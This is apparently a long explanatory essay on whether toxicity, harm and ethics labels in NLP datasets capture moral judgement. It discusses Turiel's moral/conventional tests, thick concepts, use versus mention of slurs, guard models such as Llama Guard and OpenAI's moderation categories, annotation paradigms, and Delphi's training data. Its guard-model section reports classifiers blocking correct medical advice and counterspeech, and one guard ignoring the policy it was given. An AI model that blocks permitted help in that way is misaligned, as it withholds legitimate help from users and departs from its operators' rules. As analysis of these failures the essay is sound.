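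Suppose the landlord does mention race, but as a compliment: "Your people are so close-knit that I'm sure you'd be happier among them." Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) warn in *Subjective Isms?* that annotators may miss the harm in such "benevolent" prejudice, like the claim that women need to be protected, because it sounds kind. They argue that dataset builders should stop treating hate and offence as one thing. Whether a remark expresses a stereotype doesn't depend on who is reading it, but how much it offends does. They recommend labelling hate and offence separately and asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group.

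This would improve on a single toxicity label, since an annotator can find a stereotype in a text without being upset by it. But annotators still wouldn't be judging whether the text is morally wrong. A historian who describes a stereotype also refers to it, and the landlord's original letter contains no stereotype.

A blackmailer would often break no law by telling a wife the truth about her husband, or by asking the husband for money. He does wrong by making his silence conditional on payment, and philosophers and lawyers still disagree about exactly why this is wrong. An annotator looking for threats might catch a blackmail letter, but one who checked its requests and statements separately for anything forbidden could miss it.

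### Moral rules and conventions

Whether the family did anything wrong depends partly on whether the rule against eating one's pet is a moral rule or more of a convention, like the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing how children draw this distinction, using a method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A child hears about a misdeed, such as pushing someone off a swing or calling the teacher by her first name. The experimenter asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. The child then explains why.

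Turiel counts a child's judgement as moral if the child says the act would be wrong wherever it happens and whatever the authorities permit. He counts it as conventional if the wrongness depends on a local rule that someone could change. By age four, most children treat hitting another child as a moral wrong and calling the teacher by her first name as a conventional one. They also tend to rate moral transgressions as more serious and to explain them by pointing to a victim.

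These questions are meant to identify which judgements are moral, not which are correct. The encyclopedia's article criticises researchers in this tradition for sometimes writing as if they had shown a judgement to be true when they had shown only that it was a moral one.

A team that labels comments could borrow Turiel's approach and ask, "Would it still be wrong to post this if the site allowed it?" Many people would probably say that threatening to burn down someone's house would still be wrong, but swearing on a football forum wouldn't be. Jigsaw's annotators weren't asked to separate these judgements, so either could lead to a toxicity label.

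There is good evidence that the questions don't sort adults' judgements as neatly as children's. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed that researchers had tested harmful acts almost entirely with playground examples, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 adults online about examples from adult life. Each person saw two versions of one scenario, usually the same harmful act with and without an authority's permission, and said whether the act was OK in each.

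Respondents' judgements of harmful acts depended partly on whether an authority permitted them. The physical abuse of commandos in a mock interrogation was acceptable to 58% of respondents when the Pentagon allowed it, and to 9% when the Pentagon had banned it. Acceptance of a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil fell from 44% when spanking was allowed to 5% when it was banned. Judgements also varied with time and place. Many respondents accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago but not if it happened in 2004, and 11% accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South.

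*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies that the victims in several of these scenarios had broken a rule. The harm was a punishment, and people can reasonably think that authority affects whether it is acceptable to punish someone, but not whether it is acceptable to hurt an innocent person. This fits the pupil well but not the commandos, who had broken no rule. However, someone who joins a course that openly includes rough interrogations has agreed to something that a trainee protected by a ban has not. In both cases, permission may be morally relevant, so someone who cares about it isn't necessarily treating the rule as a convention.

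That reply works less well for hitting, one of the playground examples, which 52% of people accepted when it was allowed and 14% when it was forbidden. Hair-pulling fits Turiel's account much better, since only 14% accepted it even with permission. The order in which people saw the two versions also affected their answers in most scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear what to make of this. A dataset builder would still learn more from a question about permission than from one about rudeness alone, but a "no" wouldn't prove that the annotator's objection had never been moral.

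### Can people condemn an act that harms nobody?

Turiel also expected people to treat an act as a moral transgression only if they saw harm, injustice or a violated right in it. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found apparent exceptions among orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, who judged it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people believed the meal would deny the father's soul salvation, so by their own beliefs the son was doing terrible harm.

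Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, used stories written to have no victim. In these stories, a family eats its dead dog, a person cleans the toilet with the national flag, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. They interviewed 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. They asked whether anyone was hurt, and who, and how, rather than assuming that the acts would seem harmless. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for one country to have the custom and another not.

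Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, took a moral stance against them. Social status made a much bigger difference than city. Among the people who moralised, emotional reactions to a story predicted their judgements better than their views on whether it involved harm.

If the result holds, people can sincerely judge an act wrong without thinking that it hurts anyone, and a harm label would miss some of their moral judgements. But some of the answers that Haidt and colleagues counted as moral might have been classed as conventional under Turiel's tests. They asked about punishment, which Turiel's school rejects as a test of moral judgement because people also punish breaches of convention, and they asked nothing about authority.

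Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward offered a different reply in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). They argued that people understand wrongdoing as one person harming another, and so fill in a victim when a story includes only a wrongdoer. In five studies, they found that participants perceived victims in supposedly harmless wrongs and that such acts automatically brought harm to mind. They concluded that people don't need to invent harm to justify a verdict they have already reached.

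An earlier result reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same conclusion. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had described a dinner guest who spits in his own water before drinking it, as an example of a disgusting but harmless act. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron asked people about the story in 2009, 71% said that the other guests were negatively affected. People who saw harm were also more likely to say the spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it.

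However, the same article describes two more recent studies in which Berniūnas and colleagues combined stories like Haidt's with questions much closer to Turiel's. Participants called many of the acts harmless but still judged them in the way Turiel considers moral. Perceived harm therefore probably explains much but not all of moral condemnation.

Even if people saw a victim in everything they condemned, there might not be one. Someone who doesn't believe in souls will not accept that the son's chicken dinner hurt his father. And if annotators tend to perceive harm in whatever they already think wrong, their harm labels will agree with their moral judgements because both come from the same reaction. The agreement would then not be independent confirmation of either.

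The table's "not obviously" for the dog also depends on a theory of harm. Some utilitarians count distress at other people's private conduct as a harm, as The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains. On that view, the family's meal could harm a neighbour who found out about it. But the meal wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because a utilitarian would also have to weigh the family's gain and the effects of making people live by their neighbours' tastes.

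### Words that describe and evaluate

The word "toxic" makes it harder to distinguish offence, harm and moral wrongness, because it seems to both describe and condemn a comment. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts that do this "thick". Whether someone is cruel or courageous depends on what she did and why, but calling her either also evaluates her. Words such as "wrong" and "good" are "thin", because someone who hears only that an act was wrong learns almost nothing else about it.

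"Rude", the first word in Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, is a standard example in the literature on thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Philippa Foot's argument that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Calling something rude condemns it, so if Foot is right, accepting a plain description commits a person to an evaluation. An annotator who recorded only that a comment causes offence by showing disrespect would therefore have condemned it, even unintentionally.

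The usual objection is that the same reasoning fails for "lewd" in place of "rude". Many people see that a dance is overtly sexual and find nothing bad in it, but the reasoning would require them to agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. They may avoid the word "lewd" because they reject the sexual morality that usually goes with it. Someone who thinks that people owe no respect to a dictator could likewise accept that a joke insults him without counting that against the joke.

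Foot's defenders can reply that the dance is lewd whether or not anyone wants to say so. Even then, the argument shows only that a rude act is bad in some respect, not that it is wrong. Interrupting a speaker is rude, but it is the right thing to do if the building is on fire.

Philosophers also disagree about where the evaluation in a thick word comes from. Most think it is part of the word's meaning, which would explain why it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel "and not bad in any way for it". Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that it comes from general norms of conversation. Some of the best evidence for his view comes from words that people object to. Someone who rejects the ideal of chastity will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were simply part of the claim that Isolde is chaste, it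 should disappear from the last two sentences, which don't make that claim. Since people are reluctant to say those too, the praise seems to come with the choice of word.

"Toxic" probably works in a similar way. A developer can define it technically, as Jigsaw did, so that a positive label means only that a comment is rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave the discussion. That definition implies no moral verdict. But a person who reads "Your comment was toxic" under something she wrote will usually take it as criticism, and quite possibly as moral criticism, however the developer defines the word.

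A moderator can say, "The system marked this as toxic because it quotes a slur, but the author did nothing wrong," without contradicting herself. This suggests that the label at most implies a moral verdict, rather than stating one. A score used only to decide which comments a moderator reads first doesn't even imply a verdict, because nobody is using the word "toxic" to tell anyone anything about the author.

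Thick concepts also make it difficult to write instructions for annotators. Selfish acts involve putting oneself first, but a woman who eats her own lunch puts herself first and isn't selfish. Many philosophers therefore think that an outsider who learned only the descriptive part of a thick word could not apply it as fluent users do, because fluent users rely on a sense of what is objectionable. If these philosophers are right, no checklist of insults and tones will fully replace annotators' own judgement of what counts as disrespect. A classifier trained on annotators' labels may reproduce those judgements well on familiar comments but mislabel an unusual one whose correct label depends on that sense of what is objectionable.

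### Using a slur and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Someone who repeats a slur to condemn it is mentioning the slur. People who answer hateful or false claims online, a practice known as counterspeech, often have to mention what they oppose.

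In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They took existing collections that pair hateful statements with experts' replies. In one pair, the statement is "Jews are born greedy" and the reply explains that the charge arises from medieval stereotypes. They then had each system classify the texts as hateful or not. A good classifier would flag all the statements and none of the replies.

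| Classifier | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |

The margins of error are wide, about 7.5 percentage points either way for Perspective's rate of flagging counterspeech as toxic. Still, the system in the top row flagged a slightly larger share of the counterspeech than of the hateful statements (24% against 22%). Perspective's insult score left most of the counterspeech unflagged, mainly because it flagged very little of anything. On a separate collection of false claims and corrections, mostly about Covid vaccines, a classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the corrections, while GPT-4 flagged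 10%.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the answers that defended Jewish people but only about 1% of those that defended women or migrants. It also flagged 25% of corrections that contained quotation marks, against 10% of those that didn't, although quotation marks usually show that the words are someone else's. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote harsher language word for word because quotation lets them distance themselves from it.

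They also asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned the objectionable words. GPT-4 misclassified 16% of the counterspeech when it answered this question wrongly, compared with 5% when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that mistaking mention for use causes the false alarms, though some texts may be hard enough to cause both mistakes.

GPT-4 did much better when its prompt included a definition of the distinction, some worked examples, a statement that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and an instruction to reason step by step. It then flagged 1.6% of the answers to hate speech as hateful, down from 8.9%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. These models date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may need less help.

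Some of the problem starts with the question annotators are asked. Gligorić and colleagues quote a typical one, which asks whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". A text that quotes a slur does contain hateful language, so an annotator who answers yes has followed the instructions, and a classifier that learns to flag the text has learned the label correctly. It is a mistake to read that label as a judgement of the person who quoted the slur.

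Quoting offensive language doesn't always excuse it, either. Some people think nobody should say certain slurs aloud, even to condemn them, at least when a milder substitute such as "the N-word" is available. A writer can also quote abuse because he enjoys repeating it, or pose as a critic to spread it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to allow counterspeech might also allow some of this.

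## Harm labels under a written safety policy

People disagree about what counts as harmful, but companies that run chatbots need many thousands of texts sorted consistently. They usually rely on a written policy that lists what the chatbot must not produce. A harm label such as "unsafe" means only that a text falls in one of the listed categories.

A guard model is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs and outputs against a written safety policy. *Llama Guard* (2023), a paper by Meta's researchers, explains that before building one, a developer needs a taxonomy, which lists the kinds of risk, and risk guidelines, which set the line between acceptable and unacceptable text within each kind. The researchers found no single standard, so they wrote a sample taxonomy. Annotators or other models apply the policy to example texts, and the guard model learns from their labels.

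### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, is itself a language model. The prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains a conversation, a list of categories, and an instruction to check for unsafe content "according to our safety policy". The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories violated.

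Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father should stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, before he has a tooth out, and the chatbot gives the same advice his cardiologist would. Llama Guard 4's sixth category covers responses that contain specialised medical advice, so a guard that applied the definition literally would output "unsafe" and "S6", even if the advice was right and helped him.

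Developers who want a numerical score can use the probability that the model's answer will begin with "unsafe", as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes for an earlier version. They can then set a threshold. Like a toxicity score, this probability measures likelihood rather than severity, so the warfarin advice could score higher than a vaguely worded recipe for nerve gas.

Some newer guards have no fixed list of harms. *LPG* (2026) describes "policy-aware" guards, which read a policy in ordinary language each time they run, so a company can change its rules without retraining the model. According to *GSPR* (2025), common guards may fail on unfamiliar rules, such as a university's policy on academic integrity. That policy might prohibit a finished essay on *Hamlet* that a theatre's website would allow. By Turiel's tests, a verdict is conventional if it depends on a rule that someone could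 change. A policy can also include moral rules, but the guard applies them in the same way as a ban on mentioning competitors.

A guard may not apply the policy it is given. In tests reported in *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard received the policy but kept using its own fixed taxonomy. The researchers counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as a violation. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a mode that saves time by reasoning through the policy only when it has low confidence in its first answer.

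*ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that the final label doesn't show whether a guard applied the policy correctly, so its developers train their guard to write out its reasons. During training, however, a teacher model receives the correct verdict and then writes reasons for it. The developers discard reasons that fail to justify the verdict. This keeps the remaining reasons relevant, but doesn't show that the trained guard reaches its verdicts for similar reasons.

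### What the categories rest on

Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for attacks on the software that runs a model's code. The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, defines each category in a sentence or two. OpenAI scores text in thirteen categories and marks it as "flagged" if any of them applies.

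The definitions don't explain why each category is on the list. The table sorts the categories by the reason that seems to best explain their inclusion, though several could go in more than one row.

| Likely main reason | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Most people think the conduct seriously wrong | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; hate | Harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; sexual content involving minors; instructions for violent wrongdoing |
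| The law forbids it | Non-violent crimes | Instructions for other illicit acts |
| It could expose the provider to lawsuits or attacks | Defamation; specialised advice; intellectual property; code interpreter abuse | None |
| Some audiences don't want to see it | Sexual content | Sexual content; violence; graphic violence |
| Someone needs protection, even if nobody is at fault | Privacy; suicide and self-harm; elections | Self-harm; instructions for self-harm; intent to self-harm |

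Even the definitions in the top row depend on the law. Meta defines violent crimes as "unlawful violence" toward people or animals, which sensibly excludes boxing and self-defence but makes the label depend on legislation. Its sex-related crimes include prostitution, which is legal in some countries, and the definition leaves open which country's law applies. In 1850, a guard using Meta's definitions would have had to flag advice on hiding a person who had escaped from slavery, because the advice enabled a non-violent crime.

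Defamation is more clearly a legal category. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Spreading lies about a woman who died last week can be just as wrong, but in English and American law her family generally can't sue for libel on her behalf. The restriction to living people makes more sense as protection from lawsuits than as a moral distinction.

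"Specialised advice" also looks like a rule about liability. Meta's rule is that AI models should not create content that contains specialised financial, medical or legal advice, but a doctor who gives the same advice is doing her job. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) observe in *Just a strange pic* that industry safety evaluations include legal liability and compliance, so the party at risk is sometimes the company itself. There may still be a good moral case for the rule, since a chatbot that advises millions of patients will sometimes give dangerous advice. That risk is a reason for caution about the whole practice, but a single correct answer can still break the rule without wronging anyone.

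OpenAI's category for intent to self-harm is even further from a moral verdict. If a man writes that he plans to hurt himself tonight, his message should get a positive label because the operator needs to know that he is in danger, but hardly anyone would want the label to count as a criticism of him.

The two companies' lists also differ on what is unsafe. Correct medical advice falls in one of Meta's categories but none of OpenAI's. One of OpenAI's categories covers a graphic report from a battlefield, which Meta's cover only if the report endorses the violence or demeans a group. Meta's own definitions vary between its model card and its documentation. The model card limits hate to content that demeans or dehumanises people, while the documentation adds content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. The card also limits its privacy category to information that could undermine someone's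 security, and the documentation does not.

Accuracy also differs between categories. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports a statistic for how well scores separate violations from other text, where 1 is perfect. It is 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Rare categories tend to have lower values, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that threats are harder to recognise. Still, the overall "flagged" result combines a category based mostly on taste, which the model detects well, with a much more serious one that it may detect poorly.

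### Asking for a view or applying a rule

A written safety policy changes both what annotators do and what their labels mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule regardless of their own view. Harm labels under a safety policy are prescriptive, so they record what the policy requires, whereas descriptive labels work like a survey of annotators' views.

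Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 tweets from an existing hate-speech dataset. They chose only tweets on which the original three annotators had split two to one, so that disagreement was likely. They assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions, and every worker labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
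|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, like the agreement statistics for toxicity labels. Agreement was 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

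Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between annotators, but a one-sentence definition had no detectable effect. Annotators with the short definition also tended to disagree about the same tweets as annotators who gave their personal views, which suggests that they too relied on their own views. Jigsaw's annotators had a one-sentence definition and eight examples, so toxicity labels may well have the same problem. Röttger and colleagues consider such labels an undesirable middle ground, because they are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule. The published definitions for guard models are about as short, although companies can give annotators much longer instructions. Facebook's moderators, for example, used a 300-page set that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

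Kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.78, but this could happen without the guidelines bringing anyone's moral views closer together, because the instructions told annotators to disregard whether they personally found a post hateful. If they all did so perfectly, they could agree about every tweet even if half of them thought the guidelines far too strict.

Measuring a population's moral judgements requires descriptive answers to a moral question from a representative sample, which is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and mention a toxicity study with 641 annotators but only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual answer reflects a different belief or a mistake.

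Prescriptive labels are better for checking whether texts break a rule. If annotators disagree, someone has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the dataset's builders can try to fix either. If the rule expresses a moral view, the labels apply the policy writer's view to new texts, and agreement among annotators adds no support for that view. People can at least read a written rule and say which part they reject, which they can't do with a crowd's unstated standards.

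### "It contains X" and "it breaks the rule against X"

Suppose a forum bans obscene language. The forum could enforce the ban by asking annotators whether comments contain obscene language, training a classifier on their answers, and treating every positive label as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that telling annotators about the ban changes their answers considerably, although logically it should make no difference.

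Researchers wrote four simple rules, modelled on real ones, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. An item broke a rule if it had at least one of three features.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Average net gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points | About 10 points |
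| Meal, for a school | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |
| Pet, for a block of flats | Large dog; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points | About 20 points |
| Comment, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points | About 10 points |

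The comments came from Civil Comments. For every item, 20 crowd workers in the United States or Canada said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then used those answers to determine whether the item broke the rule. Another 20 people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. Across these two conditions and a third, 3,373 people took part.

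People were less likely to report a violation than to report features that together made up a violation. The net gap in the table is the violation rate researchers worked out from the features minus the rate people reported, in percentage points. The absolute gap is the average size of the difference for each item, ignoring direction. It is larger because differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

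The results varied a lot around the averages. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63% for meals whose features people disagreed about substantially. Under a dress code, for example, people can easily disagree about whether a skirt is short, while approving a suit takes little judgement.

Part of the gap could come from combining the answers to three questions, since each question is another chance to say yes by mistake. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of a false yes, about 14% of non-violating items would count as violations. But people who saw the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present, so combining the answers can't explain the whole gap.

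Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. They told some participants the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but not the rule. The gap remained, and in the comment dataset the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking about the features before or after the verdict.

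Their own explanation is that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A mistake about a feature merely describes the world incorrectly, but a mistaken accusation can hurt someone. Standard decision theory shows how this could produce the gap. Let *p* be an annotator's probability that a skirt really is short, *a* the cost of wrongly reporting a violation, and *b* the cost of missing one. She should report a violation only if

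*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, an annotator needs to think a violation more than 50% likely before she labels it as one. If a false accusation is three times as bad, she needs to think it more than 75% likely. An annotator who thinks it 60% likely that a skirt is short would therefore answer yes when asked whether it is short, but no when asked whether its wearer broke the dress code.

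This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the downsides people had in mind, and the accusations had no real consequences. The researchers also picked items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary clothes and comments, most of which aren't borderline.

Classifiers trained on the feature answers were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on violations than classifiers trained on such verdicts, and they raised more false alarms. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from a small language model to a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model and training it on verdicts instead improved it by 5.5%. Some of the differences were not statistically significant after correction for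 multiple tests.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's direct verdicts as the correct answers because the aim is to automate human judgement. A strict headteacher could object that the lenient annotators were wrong, since a short skirt breaks the dress code even if people are reluctant to say so. But "short" is vague, so there may be no precise fact that settles whether a skirt breaks the code. And a school that wants software to decide as people would has to collect the decisions people make when they know they are applying the rule.

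Röttger and colleagues' distinction doesn't solve this problem. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of its kinds of annotation as questions of fact, because an annotator can say that a post meets the criteria for hate speech without saying that anyone should remove it. They propose that developers disclose the exact question annotators answered. At a minimum, a developer who trains a model on answers about factual features should say so, describe the test data and warn that the model may do worse at judging violations. The simplest step for people who use such a model is to test it on direct verdicts from their own setting.

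The study also shows a weakness in moral inferences from labels. Inferring "posting it was wrong" from "this comment contains obscene language" assumes that the comment breaks a rule and that breaking the rule is wrong. Participants didn't consistently treat the labelled features as a violation, although the rule mentioned nothing else. The experiment didn't ask whether breaking the rule was wrong, which would take a moral argument to establish. If people hesitate to report a breach of a dress code, they may well hesitate more to call someone's conduct immoral.

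A fairly small gap in answers can change a decision. For example, if 54% of people said a comment contained obscene language but only 46% said it broke the rule against obscene language, a site that follows the majority would remove the comment if it asked the first question and keep it if it asked the second.

### Moral reasons that nobody asked for

Annotators don't always answer only the question they are asked, so moral judgement can also influence labels that aren't meant to measure it. Wang and colleagues showed 637 people about 50 AI-generated images each, with the text prompts that produced them. The 1,000 image-prompt pairs came from a collection of prompts that people had designed to make image generators produce unsafe images. Participants rated how "harmful or offensive" each image was to them and would be to others, ticked reasons such as violence or stereotypes, and left 5,372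 optional comments.

The researchers used GPT-4o to look for six kinds of moral concern: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It found none in the task instructions, but found at least one in 7.0% of the image prompts and 24.4% of the comments. Images that drew comments about care, equality or purity tended to get higher harm ratings. There also tended to be slightly less agreement about images that drew comments about care or purity.

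The 24.4% figure is a rough estimate. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had labelled, it found 42% of the expressions of care and 20% of the expressions of purity, and most of its purity labels were wrong. People commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated, so the comments with moral content cover about 4% of all ratings. Other raters may have had moral reasons that they didn't state.

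These annotators were instructed to refer to "your unique values and your personal experiences", which is close to descriptive annotation and invites moral reasoning even though it doesn't mention morality. Their task was therefore not a neutral, rule-based one, and the study can't show how often annotators would use moral reasoning under a strict written policy. Röttger and colleagues say that every set of guidelines has gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgement, so some moral reasoning probably affects labels under a strict policy too.

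The comments show that the ratings reflect many things besides moral concern. Some people found faces disturbing that the image generator had distorted by mistake. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, and one wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 people ticked violence, and several explained that the paint looked like blood. A harm score averaged over such ratings will include some moral judgement, but the score doesn't show how much.

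### What users hear in "harmful"

The companies that make guard models can reply that they never offered their labels as moral verdicts. Meta's template refers to "our safety policy", and OpenAI tells developers to use its results to enforce "your application's policy". This is a good defence, because companies, like moderators, don't need a moral reason to refuse something. A bank's chatbot can refuse to discuss cancer treatment simply because the bank doesn't want to provide that service.

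However, the companies' own terms suggest moral judgement. "Harmful" normally suggests that someone has suffered or might suffer, and in Feinberg's sense harm is a setback that also wrongs its victim. "Hate" and "abuse" imply even more blame. Even developers may switch from policy terms to moral ones when they explain the categories to one another. For example, documentation hosted by Mintlify describes OpenAI's "illicit" category as "Instructions for wrongdoing", although an act can be illicit without being morally wrong.

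Suppose the woman who asked about her father's warfarin sees the notice "This response was blocked because it may be harmful." She might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the advice was dangerous or that she shouldn't have asked. It isn't clear how many users read such notices as criticism, but a company could avoid the problem by writing "This service doesn't give advice about medicines." Llama Guard 4 already returns the code of the category a text violates, so the developer has the information to write a more accurate notice.

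The defence also limits what a company can claim from good results. If "unsafe" means only that a response breaks the policy, the company can claim that a chatbot that hardly ever gives unsafe responses follows the policy well. It would need different evidence to show that the chatbot has good moral judgement.

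## Labels that ask directly whether an act is wrong

Several research groups have built large datasets of everyday acts labelled with verdicts such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". One group used them to train Delphi, a program that gives a verdict on any act a user describes. Delphi's public demonstration received more than four million queries. The datasets' ethics labels are much better candidates for measuring moral judgement than toxicity or harm labels, but in most of the datasets, annotators did not answer the question "Is this act wrong?"

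### What the annotators did

ETHICS (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to asking directly whether an act is wrong. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Each item in the commonsense part is a person's account of something they did, either one or two sentences by a crowd worker or up to six paragraphs from Reddit. The label marks the act as acceptable or unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided subjects that divide people, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so there was little disagreement to resolve when combining annotators' judgements. The labels are therefore a fairly good record of shared opinion, but a model's score on them doesn't measure how it handles contested cases.

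*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) asked crowd workers for rules instead of verdicts. Workers read a one-sentence situation from a Reddit forum, an advice column or a collection of short stories, and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the researchers' examples include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". The workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

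A worker, usually a different one, then rated the rule's judgement on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". This worker had to record what the rule's writer meant, even if she disagreed, and could show her disagreement only by estimating how many people would accept the rule. Most of these labels therefore record one person's opinion rather than a majority's. The scale also mixes manners with morals. Its description of "bad" includes "rude", so running a blender at 5am counts as "bad" because someone called it rude. Slashing someone's tyres counts as "very bad", the lowest point on the scale, so murder cannot be rated any worse.

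Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built Scruples from 32,000 anecdotes on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was at fault. Scruples also contains pairs of short descriptions of acts. Talat, Blix and colleagues explain in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that annotators chose the less ethical act in each pair. This choice ranks the two acts but doesn't show whether either is wrong. Someone who must choose between arriving late and forgetting a birthday will pick one, even if she thinks neither is wrong.

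Jiang and colleagues combined parts of these three datasets with parts of two others to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million examples. They kept the original judgements but rewrote the items in several forms.

| Source | Examples | Where the label came from | Sample item and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | The judgement in a rule that a worker wrote | "Change plans if there's a good reason": okay |
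| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Workers wrote one act that followed a given norm and one that broke it | "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags": fine |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Annotators chose the less ethical of two acts | Stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" or "over a cheeseburger" (a pair from Delphi's demonstration) |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Annotators marked online posts as offensive or lewd | "Posting guys, I beat cancer patients": bad |
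| ETHICS | 20,948 | A verdict on a short account | "I used the food with permission": good |

Social Chemistry supplies about 87% of the examples, roughly five for each rule its workers wrote. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the rules by turning statements into questions, adding background and reversing judgements. For example, they used the rule that it's okay to turn down trips to make the statement that it's wrong to do so, with the answer "No, it's ok". This helps a model handle different wordings, but it doesn't add new moral judgements.

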